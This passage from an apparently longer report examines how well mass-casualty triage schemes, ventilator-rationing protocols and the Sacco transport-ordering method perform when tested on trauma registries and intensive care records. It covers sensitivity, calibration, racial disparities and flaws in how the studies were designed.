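| START / CareFlight | 6 | 55.8% / 51.5%* | 94.9% / 96.3%* | 23.6 / 27.8 |
| START / Military Sieve | 4 | 43.9% / 49.4% | 91.2% / 91.8%* | 8.1 / 10.9* |
| Military Sieve / CareFlight | 4 | 49.5% / 38.7% | 91.3% / 93.3% | 10.3 / 8.8* |

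*No statistically significant difference.

The diagnostic odds ratio combines both kinds of error. It is the odds of a red tag for a critical patient divided by the odds for any other patient. For START in the top row, those odds are about 1.37 (57.8 to 42.2) and 0.068 (6.4 to 93.6), which gives a ratio of about 20.

The clearest result is that the Triage Sieve misses more critical patients than START. START had the higher sensitivity in all five studies, though the gap ranged from 1.5 to 40 percentage points. In Malik and colleagues' data, which the meta-analysis left out, START's sensitivity was also higher among adults under 65, at 53.7% against 41.8% for the Triage Sieve. A plausible reason is that the Triage Sieve does not check mental state, while all the other schemes in the review do.

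START's own sensitivity is much less certain. It is 57.8% in one row of the table and 43.9% in another because the rows draw on different studies. One study of the registry for England and Wales supplied 127,233 of the 133,095 patients in the START data. Pooling all the patients would give a sensitivity of 31%. The table's figures are higher because the statistical model lets the true sensitivity vary between studies, which gives small studies far more weight than their share of patients, and most of the small studies found higher sensitivities.

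Marcussen and colleagues rated every study at risk of bias. A single unclear item was enough for that rating, but ten of the twelve studies were at high risk in how they selected patients, mainly because researchers had dropped incomplete records. Eight were at high risk in how they filled in missing observations. The reviewers concluded that ambulance services should reconsider using the Triage Sieve, but that the evidence was too weak to name the most accurate scheme.

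### What the code has to make up

Most registries don't record whether a patient had a pulse at the wrist, so researchers use systolic blood pressure instead. The cut-offs in the twelve studies ranged from 80 to 110 mmHg. A woman with a pressure of 95 would be counted as having a pulse in some studies but not in others, and under START that can decide whether she is categorised as yellow or red. Marcussen and colleagues cite evidence that the choice of cut-off changes a scheme's measured accuracy. *Impact of systolic blood pressure limits on the diagnostic value* examined the problem in 492 helicopter patients, using categories that experienced disaster doctors had assigned without following any scheme.

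Nearly all the studies also assumed that nobody could walk, but most schemes begin by sending anyone who can walk to the green area. If a man with a ruptured spleen walks there, the responder doesn't count his breaths or feel for his pulse. A registry study skips the walking check and classifies him as red because his vital signs are abnormal, so it counts him as correctly identified when the scheme would have missed him. Malik and colleagues cite a Dutch study of an aeroplane crash that found serious injuries in 17% of the casualties who could walk.

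Some checks had to be left out of the test. The BCD sieve starts with a check for catastrophic bleeding, but the registry has no field for it. The team therefore tested the sieve without its first step, which may be the most important one in a bombing or a shooting.

Breathing tubes cause a subtler problem because they can affect both the triage tag and the standard used to judge it. Malik and colleagues assumed that a patient given a tube at the scene couldn't breathe, which most of the schemes can treat as a reason for a red tag. The same tube also made the patient immediate under the Lerner criteria. A red tag for the drunk man who got a tube only for his helicopter flight would therefore count as correct. Airway procedures qualified 85.3% of the immediate patients, but that figure includes procedures in hospital, so the size of the overlap isn't clear. Xu and colleagues made the same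 assumption when they trained machine-learning models on this registry, and inability to breathe was among the three best predictors of needing urgent treatment. An AI benchmark built from hospital records could have the same flaw if a recorded treatment determines both an input and the correct answer.

Missing records are also a problem, since crews may have the least time to keep records for the sickest patients. In their study of children, Malik and colleagues had to exclude 10,171 of 15,133 patients, and 3.1% of those excluded had died, compared with 1.1% of those kept. They excluded only 9.2% of the adults, which is surprising because *Major incident triage and the implementation of a new triage tool* reports complete prehospital data for just 37.2% of adult cases in the same registry up to 2014. In that paper, the developers of the MPTT-24 used vital signs from the hospital instead,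 and found that the median and spread were almost identical in patients who had both sets. That is reassuring about the group, but individual changes could still cancel out if one bleeding patient improved on the way to hospital while another got worse.

The twelve studies are also not all independent, because three used the same 127,233 civilians and two used the same 3,654 military patients. Marcussen and colleagues removed the duplicates before pooling, but someone reading the papers one by one could easily mistake a reanalysis of the same patients for a replication.

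James Vassallo's group wrote half of the twelve studies, several of which tested the group's own schemes. Vassallo, Horne and Smith explain in *Triage and the Modified Physiological Triage Tool-24 (MPTT-24)* that they chose the original MPTT's thresholds by fitting them to a military registry. The MPTT's sensitivity was 69.9% in military patients and 57.6% in civilians. Fitting a rule too closely to its developers' data often causes such a drop, but different injuries probably explain much of this one, because the older Military Sieve's sensitivity fell even more, from 43.8% to 28.0%. Vassallo also co-wrote Malik's study, in which the MPTT did badly. Another co-author, Timothy Hodgetts, helped write the article that the study cites for the first appearance of the winning BCD sieve.

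### From the registry to a disaster

To choose a scheme for disasters on the strength of registry results, a service has to accept an argument that researchers rarely write out in full:

1. Disaster casualties have much the same injuries as registry patients.
2. A responder at the scene would find the vital signs that the record contains.
3. Treatment is as available as it was for the registry patients, so the same people need red tags.
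4. Responders apply the scheme exactly as the code does.
5. So the scheme will be about as accurate in a disaster as it was in the registry.

The assumption about injuries is doubtful for bombings and shootings. The median patient in Malik and colleagues' study was 66 years old, and 58% had fallen less than two metres. Blasts and shootings injured only 582 of the 195,709 patients. In the British military registry, by contrast, 98% of patients were men, the median age was 24, and explosions or gunshots had injured nine in ten. A concert audience is unlikely to resemble either group.

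Registries also leave out people with minor injuries and people who die before reaching hospital. The registry for England and Wales includes people who stay in hospital for more than three days, go to intensive care or die in hospital. Alberta's, which *The Use of the Shock Index to Classify Patients* draws on, includes people admitted to trauma centres with an Injury Severity Score of at least 12 or a penetrating injury, and those who die in the emergency department. Malik and colleagues found no adults who met the definition of a minor casualty, although they expect such people to be the majority in a major incident. They argue that the walking wounded do well whatever care they get. That may be true, but their data cannot show whether a triage scheme would tie up ambulances by giving red tags to frightened people with sprained wrists.

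Their stronger defence is that someone who dies before reaching hospital on an ordinary day would be even less likely to survive the delays of a disaster. But this doesn't cover a casualty who bleeds to death because the nearest responder was following a slow triage scheme.

The measurement assumption fails wherever the code has to infer a value, and conditions at a disaster scene weaken it further. An ambulance crew with one patient has a monitor and some quiet, whereas a responder after an explosion may be counting breaths in the dark while people shout.

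The assumption about resources is false by definition in a mass-casualty incident. A registry patient with a slow bleed might safely wait five hours for an operation because a nurse checks on him every fifteen minutes. If he spends those hours unmonitored in a field, he may need a red tag. Shortages affect every scheme, so the ranking of schemes could stay the same even if the exact percentages change.

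Malik and colleagues see an advantage in having code apply a scheme perfectly, because the results show what its physiological checks can achieve without human error. Those results are useful, but they aren't an upper limit on accuracy. Responders can depart from a scheme for good reasons, such as noticing that someone looks very pale, as well as bad ones.

The comparison between START and the Triage Sieve is probably relevant to disasters, since it had the same result in soldiers and civilians. The percentages themselves generalize poorly. START's sensitivity ranged from 29% to 85% in those five studies, and nobody can predict which figure would apply to the next train crash.

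### How the mix of casualties changes what a red tag means

Even if sensitivity and specificity carried over perfectly, the share of red tags that are correct would still depend on the proportion of casualties who are critical. For example, a scheme with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 94% could be used in two incidents with 1,000 casualties each. In a bombing where 30% of casualties are critical, 150 of its 192 red tags (78%) would be correct. In a slow train derailment where 5% are critical, only 25 of 82 (30%) would be.

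| | Bombing | Derailment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical casualties | 300 | 50 |
| Critical, with a red tag | 150 | 25 |
| Not critical, with a red tag | 42 | 57 |
| Share of red tags that are right | 78% | 30% |
| Critical casualties among those without a red tag | 150 of 808 (19%) | 25 of 918 (3%) |

The general formula for the share of red tags that are right, also called the positive predictive value, is

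sensitivity × p ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)],

where p is the share of casualties who are critical.

The two incidents call for different precautions, but the first responders don't yet know which situation they are in. After the derailment, a doctor who rechecks the red area could move most of those patients to the back of the queue. After the bombing, the doctor would do more good among the people without red tags, nearly one in five of whom are critical.

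Real registries show the same effect. The MPTT-24's developers found that 86.1% of the Military Sieve's red tags were right among military patients, 47.6% of whom needed a life-saving intervention. Among civilians, 19.5% needed one, and 53.3% of the red tags were right. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much of that fall came from the change in case mix. If the scheme had kept its military sensitivity and specificity, about 62% of its red tags among civilians would have been right. Most of the remaining nine-point fall comes from its lower sensitivity in civilians.

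### A better study of everyday patients

The *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* avoids several of these problems by starting with ambulance patients instead of a registry. It covers 22 rules that ambulance crews use to decide who should go straight to a major trauma centre. Over four months in 2019 and 2020, crews in four English regions took 47,513 people with more than trivial injuries to hospital. Many would never have entered a registry, and these are the patients whom crews could take to a specialist centre unnecessarily.

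Only 3.1% of the patients had injuries that met the study's main standard, so a simple random sample would have needed about 30,000 people to include enough of them. The team used a case-cohort design instead. They drew a random sample of 1,733 patients, 54 of whom met the standard, and added the 874 others who met it and could be matched to ambulance records. They then weighted the results to estimate those for the full group. In the combined sample of 2,607, 81% of the patients flagged by the team's most specific rule had major trauma, compared with 17% in the full group after weighting.

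The researchers also planned the analysis in advance, kept the people extracting the ambulance data from knowing which patients had major trauma, and had two statisticians code the rules. To test the effect of missing data, they reran the analysis as if every incomplete record had been flagged, and then as if none had. The same four rules performed best each time.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flagged patients with major trauma |
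|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma Score | 10% | 99% | 26% |
| MATTS specific | 37% | 95% | 17% |
| MATTS balanced | 58% | 87% | 10% |
| MATTS sensitive | 72% | 76% | 7% |

No other rule matched any of these four on sensitivity while beating it on specificity. But none of the 22 came near the American College of Surgeons target of 95% sensitivity with a specificity of 65% to 75%. The team thinks such accuracy is unrealistic in the field, where crews have few tests and see the injury early. The team's three new rules were all among the top four. Unlike the MPTT's thresholds, these rules came from an expert panel, so the team hadn't fitted them to the test patients.

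The results also show that the case-mix formula is too optimistic in assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed when the casualties change. Among the best rules, the highest sensitivity for penetrating injuries was 93%, with a specificity of 39%. For blunt injuries, the highest sensitivity was 71%, with a specificity of 77%. A service that used the overall figures to plan for a stabbing attack would expect too many missed patients and too few false alarms.

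The study is limited as evidence about disasters, because its 22 rules don't include START, SALT or the sieves, and its typical patient was a woman of 75 who had fallen over at home or in the street. The team excluded people who died at the scene, and assumed that anyone without a matching entry in the trauma registry didn't have major trauma. They still applied the rules by computer, and left out any item that called for a crew's discretion. Earlier research suggests that crews apply such rules inconsistently and often overrule them, which generally raises sensitivity and slightly lowers specificity. The team therefore wants a prospective study of how crews use the new rule.

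## Testing ventilator-rationing protocols on pandemic patients

A pandemic can also bring hospitals more patients than they can treat, but over weeks instead of minutes, so staff have time to run blood tests before allocating treatment. Ventilators, which breathe for people whose lungs are failing, are likely to run short. Several American states wrote protocols for rationing them, and researchers have applied such protocols to the records of patients from the 2009 influenza pandemic and from COVID-19. But nearly everyone in those records who needed a ventilator got one, so the records contain little evidence about who would have survived without one.

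### How New York's protocol works

Most of these protocols rank patients by their Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, European intensive care specialists developed the score in the 1990s to measure how badly a patient's organs are working. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, blood pressure, brain and kidneys), so the worst possible total is 24.

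The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) use the score in a three-step protocol for adults.

1. Doctors exclude patients who would almost certainly die soon even with full treatment, such as someone whose heart has stopped and doesn't respond to the standard measures.
2. A triage officer or committee gives each remaining patient a colour. A SOFA score below 7, or the failure of a single organ, means red, the highest priority. A score of 8 to 11 means yellow, and a score above 11 means blue, or no ventilator during the shortage. Green is for people who don't need one.
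3. Doctors score everyone on a ventilator again after 48 and 120 hours, and then every 48 hours. Patients who aren't improving can lose the ventilator to someone else.

Suppose one ventilator is free and four adults need it.

| Patient | Lungs | Clotting | Liver | Blood pressure | Brain | Kidneys | SOFA | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 34 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Red |
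| Ben, 71 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Red |
| Cara, 58 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Yellow |
| Dev, 49 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 14 | Blue |

A lottery decides between Ana and Ben. Ana's lower score doesn't help her, because the task force treats patients with the same colour code as having nearly the same chance of survival. Being 37 years younger doesn't help her either. But if a 16-year-old with a red code were also waiting, they would get the ventilator, because the protocol favours children over adults in a tie.

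Ben wins the lottery. Two days later his score is still 6, and because it hasn't improved, he is now classed as yellow. If Ana is still alive and still red, and nobody else on a ventilator is yellow or blue, the triage officer can take Ben's ventilator and give it to her.

The chart has no colour for a score of exactly 7, although a footnote treats 7 as top priority. The researchers who later tested the protocol had to choose a colour themselves, and they put those patients in red.

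### How well the score predicts death

*The Simple Triage Scoring System (STSS) successfully predicts mortality* (Adeniji and Cusack, 2011) tested a SOFA-based protocol from Ontario that the British health department had recommended. It applied the protocol's exclusion rules to patients with H1N1 influenza from the 2009 pandemic. The rules would have kept five of them out of intensive care, and all five left hospital alive. Five patients can't establish an error rate, and some of the rules concerned cancers and cystic fibrosis instead of the SOFA score. But the New York task force knew of other tests on H1N1 patients, and conceded that SOFA may not give an adequate prognosis for every individual. It decided to keep the score until someone developed a better tool.

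In COVID-19 patients, age alone often predicted death better than the SOFA score. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* reports an AUC of 0.679 for SOFA and 0.795 for age, falling to 0.562 and 0.698 among those in intensive care. In intensive care patients without COVID-19, SOFA did better than age, at 0.735 against 0.628. *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model* summarises a much larger study of 15,112 patients at 86 American centres, which also found that SOFA before intubation (the insertion of a breathing tube) predicted death less well than age.

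One explanation is that severe COVID-19 is mostly lung failure, so patients who die and patients who recover may have similar results on the other five parts of the score. New York's task force had expected most influenza patients to score low for the same reason. That would put many of them in the red category, and hospitals would have to choose among them by lottery.

The results don't all agree. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* found an AUC of 0.883 in 320 COVID-19 patients at Henry Ford Hospital. Only 111 of them were intubated, though, and telling moderately ill patients from dying ones is probably easier than ranking people who all need a ventilator.

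Repeated scoring may improve predictions. In *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality*, the AUC was 0.57 for the first score and 0.77 for the average over the stay in intensive care. But that average isn't available when a triage officer has to decide, and it can include the days just before a patient died. SOFA-2, an updated score released in 2025, raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.79 across several large databases, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*. Adding age might help more, but the New York task force rejected advanced age as a criterion because it discriminates against the elderly.

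### Different protocols exclude different patients

The bioethicist Douglas White and the physician Bernard Lo proposed a protocol that adds points for chronic illness to points for a patient's SOFA score. Wunsch, Hill and colleagues compared it with New York's protocol in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (2020), using 40,439 intensive care admissions from 2014 and 2015 of patients who had been on a ventilator.

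| | New York | White and Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions in the lowest priority group | 3,612 (8.9%) | 1,738 (4.3%) |
| Of these, also lowest under the other protocol | 655 (18%) | 655 (38%) |
| Of these, highest under the other protocol | 1,434 (40%) | 580 (33%) |
| Survived to leave hospital | 38.6% | 56.2% |

Agreement between the protocols was low, with a kappa of 0.20 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Some of the disagreement is deliberate, because New York's protocol counts only survival of the present illness, whereas White and Lo's also counts survival in later years. A 70-year-old with severe lung disease and a mild infection could reasonably rank high under New York's protocol and low under White and Lo's. The lowest rankings are harder to defend, since more than a third of the patients New York's protocol ranked last, and more than half of those White and Lo's ranked last,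 left hospital alive.

The timing of the blood tests also affected the scores. When Wunsch and colleagues used each patient's worst results from the first 24 hours instead of the first results, 60% of the scores changed.

*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested the whole New York protocol, including the reassessments, on patients from the first COVID-19 wave. The researchers took 674 people who were on ventilators in one hospital system during the worst 15 days, and assumed that it could ventilate only 250 at a time. Because the protocol uses lotteries, they ran it 10,000 times. On average, 164 patients were refused a ventilator or lost one, and 44.4% of them had actually survived. Of the new patients who would have received the withdrawn ventilators, 34.8% had survived. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but a protocol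 meant to save the most lives should produce a clear gap in the other direction.

More than nine in ten of these decisions took a ventilator away from someone already using it. Nearly half of the patients who were chosen to lose a ventilator had been on it for at least a week, with a middling score or a low score that wasn't improving, and 60.6% of this group had survived. New York chose its 48- and 120-hour checks to suit the complications of severe influenza. Half of the COVID-19 patients needed a ventilator for 12 days or more, so the checks probably wrongly classified slow recovery as failure. Patients who had lasted a week had also survived some of the most dangerous days, which new patients still faced.

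In the protocol's defence, comparing patients one for one ignores how long each needs the ventilator. A patient who recovers after five weeks may have used a ventilator that could have saved two other patients in succession.

Walsh and colleagues also tried ranking the blue patients by their current scores instead of choosing among them at random. The share of rationed patients who had survived fell to 25.3%, although the number rationed rose to 188. This version still needs testing on other patients, because the team tried it on the same 674 whose data had revealed the problem.

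### Equal scores and unequal risks

A score is well calibrated if patients with a given score die about as often as it predicts. It can be well calibrated for one group but not for another, and then patients from the two groups with the same score don't have the same chance of survival.

*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined 111,885 pre-pandemic intensive care stays by Black and white patients. Among patients with scores below 6, the top priority group in a Pennsylvania protocol, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of white patients died. To measure the effect of this difference, the researchers raised the cut-off for Black patients by about two points, until Black and white patients eligible for care had the same death rate. By that measure, Black patients would wrongly lose priority in up to 15.6% of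 their stays during a severe shortage.

That figure is probably too high because it averages over everyone eligible, including the healthiest patients, while moving a cut-off affects only the people near it. Among patients with scores of 9 to 11, a slightly higher share of Black patients died than white patients (26.2% against 23.8%), so Black patients' survival advantage at low scores doesn't hold in this range.

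Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, found the same kind of error in a separate group of patients from before the pandemic. SOFA predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients, and 9.4% of all Black patients were wrongly placed below the highest priority. Creatinine, a waste product in the blood used to score kidney function, may be part of the cause, because Black patients have higher levels on average than white patients with equally good kidneys. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the error.

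Better calibration wouldn't remove every disparity. If Black patients arrive sicker, partly because of worse treatment over their lives, an accurate score will give them lower priority. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, studied 498 intensive care patients whom six Boston-area hospitals had scored in spring 2020 in case ventilators ran out. The score, which combined SOFA with long-term outlook, predicted death about equally well in Black and white patients (AUCs of 0.76 and 0.78). Yet 15.2% of Black patients fell into the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of everyone else. That group included only 12 Black patients, and the difference barely reached statistical significance. Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care*,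 found no link between race and priority in 1,127 patients at two hospitals. Miller and colleagues point out that comparing priorities this way can't detect unequal calibration, because it leaves out who survived.

Several protocols changed during the first wave. Massachusetts published its guidelines on 7 April 2020 and revised them on 20 April, after advocates objected that points for chronic illness would count against minorities and disabled people. Under the new version, doctors had to estimate whether the patient would otherwise live one year or five. In Riviello and colleagues' data, neither the chronic-illness points nor the life-expectancy points alone differed significantly by race. White and Lo revised their protocol on 22 April over concerns that it broke antidiscrimination law.

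SOFA-2 may have reduced the calibration problem. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* found similar calibration across recorded racial groups, but the score predicted too few deaths among the 14.3% of patients whose race was unknown.

### The missing outcome without a ventilator

A patient's benefit from a ventilator is their chance of surviving with it minus their chance of surviving without it, so even a perfect forecast of who survives on a ventilator wouldn't identify who benefits most. Suppose one patient has an 80% chance of surviving with a ventilator and a 50% chance with an oxygen mask, and another has a 50% chance with a ventilator and none without. A score that predicts survival on a ventilator would rank the first patient higher, but giving the only ventilator to the second would save more lives on average (0.5 rather than 0.3).

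New York's red category is meant for people likely to recover with a ventilator and unlikely to recover without one, but the SOFA cut-offs don't measure that difference. Similarly, trauma registries can't show how a treated patient would have fared untreated.

Simulations usually assume that everyone who goes without a ventilator dies. If so, a patient's benefit from a ventilator equals their chance of surviving with one, so predicting survival is enough. Riviello and colleagues defend the assumption for their patients, because doctors at the time intubated people only after other breathing support had failed. The assumption is weaker for the patients from 2014 and 2015, whose doctors faced no shortage. Wunsch and colleagues note that some patients might even do better without a ventilator, for instance by lying face down while breathing on their own.

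Survival with a ventilator also depends on whether treatment continues. Of the admissions that New York's protocol ranked lowest, 77.9% were receiving full treatment at the start of intensive care, but only 53.0% were at the end. Some patients may have died because doctors and families saw the same failing organs that SOFA measures and decided to stop treatment. Such deaths would make the score look more accurate than it would if everyone had continued treatment.

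New York's lottery could have provided some of the missing evidence. When two red patients need the same ventilator, the protocol picks one at random, so comparing the outcomes of many winners and losers would show how much ventilators help patients in that category. The comparison would not cover blue patients, because the protocol turns them away without a draw.

### Whether hospitals have used these protocols

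Hospitals seem to have formally used their rationing protocols very rarely, though the accounts conflict. Walsh and colleagues cite one case of ventilator rationing in New York City in spring 2020, which followed the state guidelines. The Boston hospitals added enough beds and ventilators to avoid using their scores. None of the 22 Midwestern hospitals in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* activated its crisis protocol or ran out of ventilators. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in 2021 that no hospital had yet needed to use its crisis standards. But *YNHHS researchers find racial disparities in one mechanism of assessing organ failure* (Yale Daily News, 2021) reported that other, unnamed institutions, especially poorly funded ones, had used SOFA to triage COVID-19 patients.

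A single case can't show whether a protocol saves lives, or even whether staff would follow it. On the worst day of Walsh and colleagues' simulation, 29 patients had to go without a ventilator, and most of them were already using one. Doctors might refuse to disconnect someone who seemed to be recovering. They might also alter a patient's score, since under New York's rules the treating doctor supplies the figures the triage officer uses to decide. Scores can also be incomplete. Among the patients the simulation classed as red, 30.7% were missing at least three of the score's six parts. The team counted the missing parts as normal, and only 20% of those patients survived.

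Defenders reply that a hospital short of ventilators has to choose somehow, and that the alternatives may be worse. The New York task force rejected first come, first served as the main rule, and noted that it disadvantages people without transport or good information. Riviello and colleagues compared their score with a lottery. When 244 patients needed ventilators and there were 140 too few, the score led to 76 additional deaths and the lottery to 88. When there were 30 too few, the score led to 8 and the lottery to 23. (The 23 should be about 19 if the same share of patients survived in both scenarios, but the score would still do much better.) Both comparisons assume that nobody survives without a ventilator.

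Other defenses of the protocols don't depend on how well they predict death. Despite their results, Walsh and colleagues say objective scores promote consistency and transparency and make decisions easier to review. New York gives the decision to a triage officer who never meets the patient, so that the bedside doctor can keep acting for that patient alone. This may spare doctors some guilt, but the state's task force also expected withdrawing ventilators to be traumatic for staff, and a simulation can't measure either effect.

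## Calculating lives saved with a model: the Sacco method

The ventilator simulations mostly assumed that anyone who went without a ventilator would die. The Sacco Triage Method instead estimates how much each casualty's chance of survival falls during the wait for an ambulance, and uses those estimates to calculate the order of transport that should leave the most people alive. William Sacco and his colleagues at ThinkSharp, a company in Maryland, conceived the method shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

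Registry studies of START and the sieves check only whether red tags were correct. In *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims*, Navin, Sacco and McGill (2009) calculate how many people would survive. They complain that nobody can measure "the greatest good for the greatest number", whereas the expected number of survivors is a definite quantity. To calculate it, they need each casualty's chance of survival at every point in the wait. They take the initial chance from patient records and its decline over time from expert opinion.

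### What the records supply

A responder gives a casualty 0 to 4 points each for breathing, pulse and movement. The total, called the RPM score (respiration, pulse, motor response), runs from 0 to 12.

| Points | Breaths a minute | Pulse | Best movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 1–9 | 1–40 | Limbs stiffen or flex when pinched |
| 2 | 36 or more | 41–60 | Pulls away from pain |
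| 3 | 25–35 | 121 or more | Reaches for the source of pain |
| 4 | 10–24 | 61–120 | Obeys commands |

In *A Disaster Doesn't Have to Be a Disaster*, a magazine article from HMP Global Learning Network, the developers score a patient who breathes 40 times a minute, has a pulse of 130 and raises an arm when asked. These signs score 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 9. START would tag this patient red for the fast breathing alone, although the developers estimate a 90% chance of survival.

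To turn scores into chances, the team fitted logistic curves to a Pennsylvania trauma registry:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w)), where w = a + b × score.

For gunshot wounds scored at the scene, a is −4.70 and b is 0.70. A score of 8 therefore gives w = 0.90 and a 71% chance of survival, and a score of 4 gives 13%. The team fitted each curve to half of the patients and tested it on the other half. In the test halves, the scene scores had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.94, about as good as established measures such as the Injury Severity Score. The gunshot curve rests on 4,156 patients, 695 of whom died. (The abstract's total of 99,369 patients adds up six samples, three scored at the scene and three at hospital, so it probably counts some people twice.)

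Researchers outside the company have tested this part of the method. Cross and Cicero (2012), in *Independent Application of the Sacco Disaster Triage Method to Pediatric Trauma Patients*, found an AUC of 0.933 for predicting death in 90,037 injured children, or 0.924 without the adjustment for age. They had to drop more than half of the 210,175 records as incomplete. Still, the score clearly predicts survival among people injured in ordinary times, when hospitals aren't overwhelmed.

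### What the experts supplied

Trauma registries don't show what happens to a gunshot victim who lies for three hours with little treatment, so Navin and colleagues asked 11 surgeons, nurses, paramedics and other emergency staff to estimate it. Each expert predicted how every starting score would change in half-hour steps over six hours, assuming basic help such as a pressure bandage but no continuous fluids or surgery. The experts then saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and estimated again, and the team took the median.

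Putting the experts' predicted scores through the gunshot curve gives these chances of survival:

| First score | Now | After 30 minutes | After 1 hour | After 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 8 | 71% | 71% | 71% | 54% |
| 7 | 54% | 23% | 13% | 4% |
| 4 | 13% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

Only the "Now" column is based on real patients' outcomes. The other columns depend on the experts' judgment and on the assumption that a patient whose score has fallen from 7 to 4 has the same chance of survival as one who scored 4 from the start.

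The estimated chance of survival after an hour is 13% for a score of 7 and 71% for a score of 8. Yet the two scores can differ by only one breath a minute, because 24 breaths earn four points and 25 earn three. Navin and colleagues smooth the estimates before using them, which should narrow the gap, but no patient data show how wide it should be.

For their earlier civilian versions, the developers measured how patients' chances of survival changed between the scene and the emergency department, and relied on experts for longer waits. But ambulance crews were presumably treating those patients on the way, so the measured change may understate how much someone left untreated at the scene would decline.

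The score can also miss an injury. The bus driver bleeding into his abdomen would score 12, or 11 if his pulse was above 120, and the experts expected a patient who scored 12 to stay there for three hours. Navin and colleagues report that military staff tagged 303 patients as immediate who had a perfect 12, and take this as a sign that the tags are unreliable. But some of those patients may have had wounds like the driver's, which a medic could suspect even when the score was normal.

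### Finding the best order

With a survival chance for each score and each half hour, choosing the order becomes a linear programming problem, a standard type that software can solve in seconds. Let V(s,t) be the number of casualties with first score s who leave in period t, and P(s,t) their chance of survival if they leave then. The aim is to

maximise the sum of V(s,t) × P(s,t) over all scores and periods,

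subject to these limits:

- In each period t, the sum of V(s,t) over all scores is at most R(t), the number of people the ambulances can carry.
- For each score s, the sum of V(s,t) over all periods is at most n(s), the number of casualties with that score.
- No V(s,t) is negative.

Navin and colleagues leave hospital capacity out of this version for simplicity. One way to include it is to count the casualties sent to each hospital h, as V(s,t,h), and require the sum over all scores to be at most C(h,t), the number hospital h can treat in period t. The developers' software stores three capacities for each hospital, from routine to maximum surge.

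In an invented example, one ambulance can carry only one of two patients at a time. Patient A's probability of survival is 0.90 if she goes now and 0.85 if she goes on the next trip. Patient B's is 0.60 now and 0.35 on the next trip.

- B first: 0.60 + 0.85 = 1.45 expected survivors
- A first: 0.90 + 0.35 = 1.25 expected survivors

B should go first. Now change only the later chances, to 0.80 for A and 0.57 for B.

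- B first: 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.40
- A first: 0.90 + 0.57 = 1.47

A should now go first. With two patients and two trips, the better choice is to send whoever would lose more by waiting. In the first version, waiting lowers B's chance of survival by 0.25 and A's by 0.05, but in the second it lowers B's by 0.03 and A's by 0.10. The starting chances, which are the ones registry data can support, are the same in both versions. If a service relied on the first set of numbers when the second was true, it would send B first and expect 0.20 more survivors than if A went first, but would get 0.07 fewer.

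### The simulated gains over START

Navin and colleagues ran 18 simulations of 60 casualties with penetrating injuries, half of them using the scene curve and half the hospital one. Patients with scores of 2, 3 or 4 were red under START, and those with 6, 7 or 8 were yellow. START's results are ranges, from the unluckiest order within each colour to the luckiest. These are five of the nine simulations that used the scene curve:

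| Patients moved per half hour | Red / yellow | Expected survivors, Sacco | Expected survivors, START |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 / 30 | 17.0 | 10.5–12.2 |
| 10 | 30 / 30 | 13.9 | 5.2–7.9 |
| 6 | 30 / 30 | 11.2 | 0.8–4.3 |
| 6 | 42 / 18 | 8.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| 6 | 18 / 42 | 13.5 | 1.4–8.4 |

The abstract reports gains from 20% to "an 18-fold increase". The largest gain is in the fourth row, which compares 8.36 survivors under the Sacco method with 0.42 under START, assuming START patients are sent in the worst possible order. With the best order, START saves 1.58. The Sacco method therefore saves about seven or eight more people out of 60, depending on the order, which would be a large benefit if it were real.

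START does badly here because it uses the first trips for people who will probably die anyway. For example, an ambulance that returns every half hour might have to carry a red patient with a score of 4 and a yellow patient with a score of 7. By the unsmoothed estimates, sending the red patient first gives 0.13 + 0.23 = 0.36 expected survivors, while sending the yellow patient first gives 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58.

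But START could not have beaten the optimal plan in these comparisons, because its order of transport is one of those the linear program can choose, and the simulation counts survivors with the same P(s,t) that the program maximises. The optimal plan would have matched or beaten START in all 18 simulations even if the experts had made up their estimates. The simulations add only the size of the gain, which depends heavily on those estimates.

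The choice of casualties also favored the Sacco method. Every red patient was less likely to survive than every yellow one, and red patients averaged about an 8% chance of survival even with immediate transport. According to the developers' own magazine article, START's red patients can score anywhere from 1 to 11. Like START, the Sacco method would often send a red patient with a 7 early, so a more realistic mix of casualties would probably narrow the gap between the two methods.

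An outside simulation found much smaller gains, although it tested a simpler rule. The rule, from Mills (2012), *Patient Prioritization and Resource Allocation in Mass Casualty Incidents*, kept START's colours but gave priority to red patients until a calculated time, then to yellow patients, and then to any remaining reds. Mills took the survival estimates from the developers' 2007 paper, *A New Resource-Constrained Triage Method Applied to Victims of Penetrating Injury*, and asked an emergency doctor how RPM scores correspond to START's colours.

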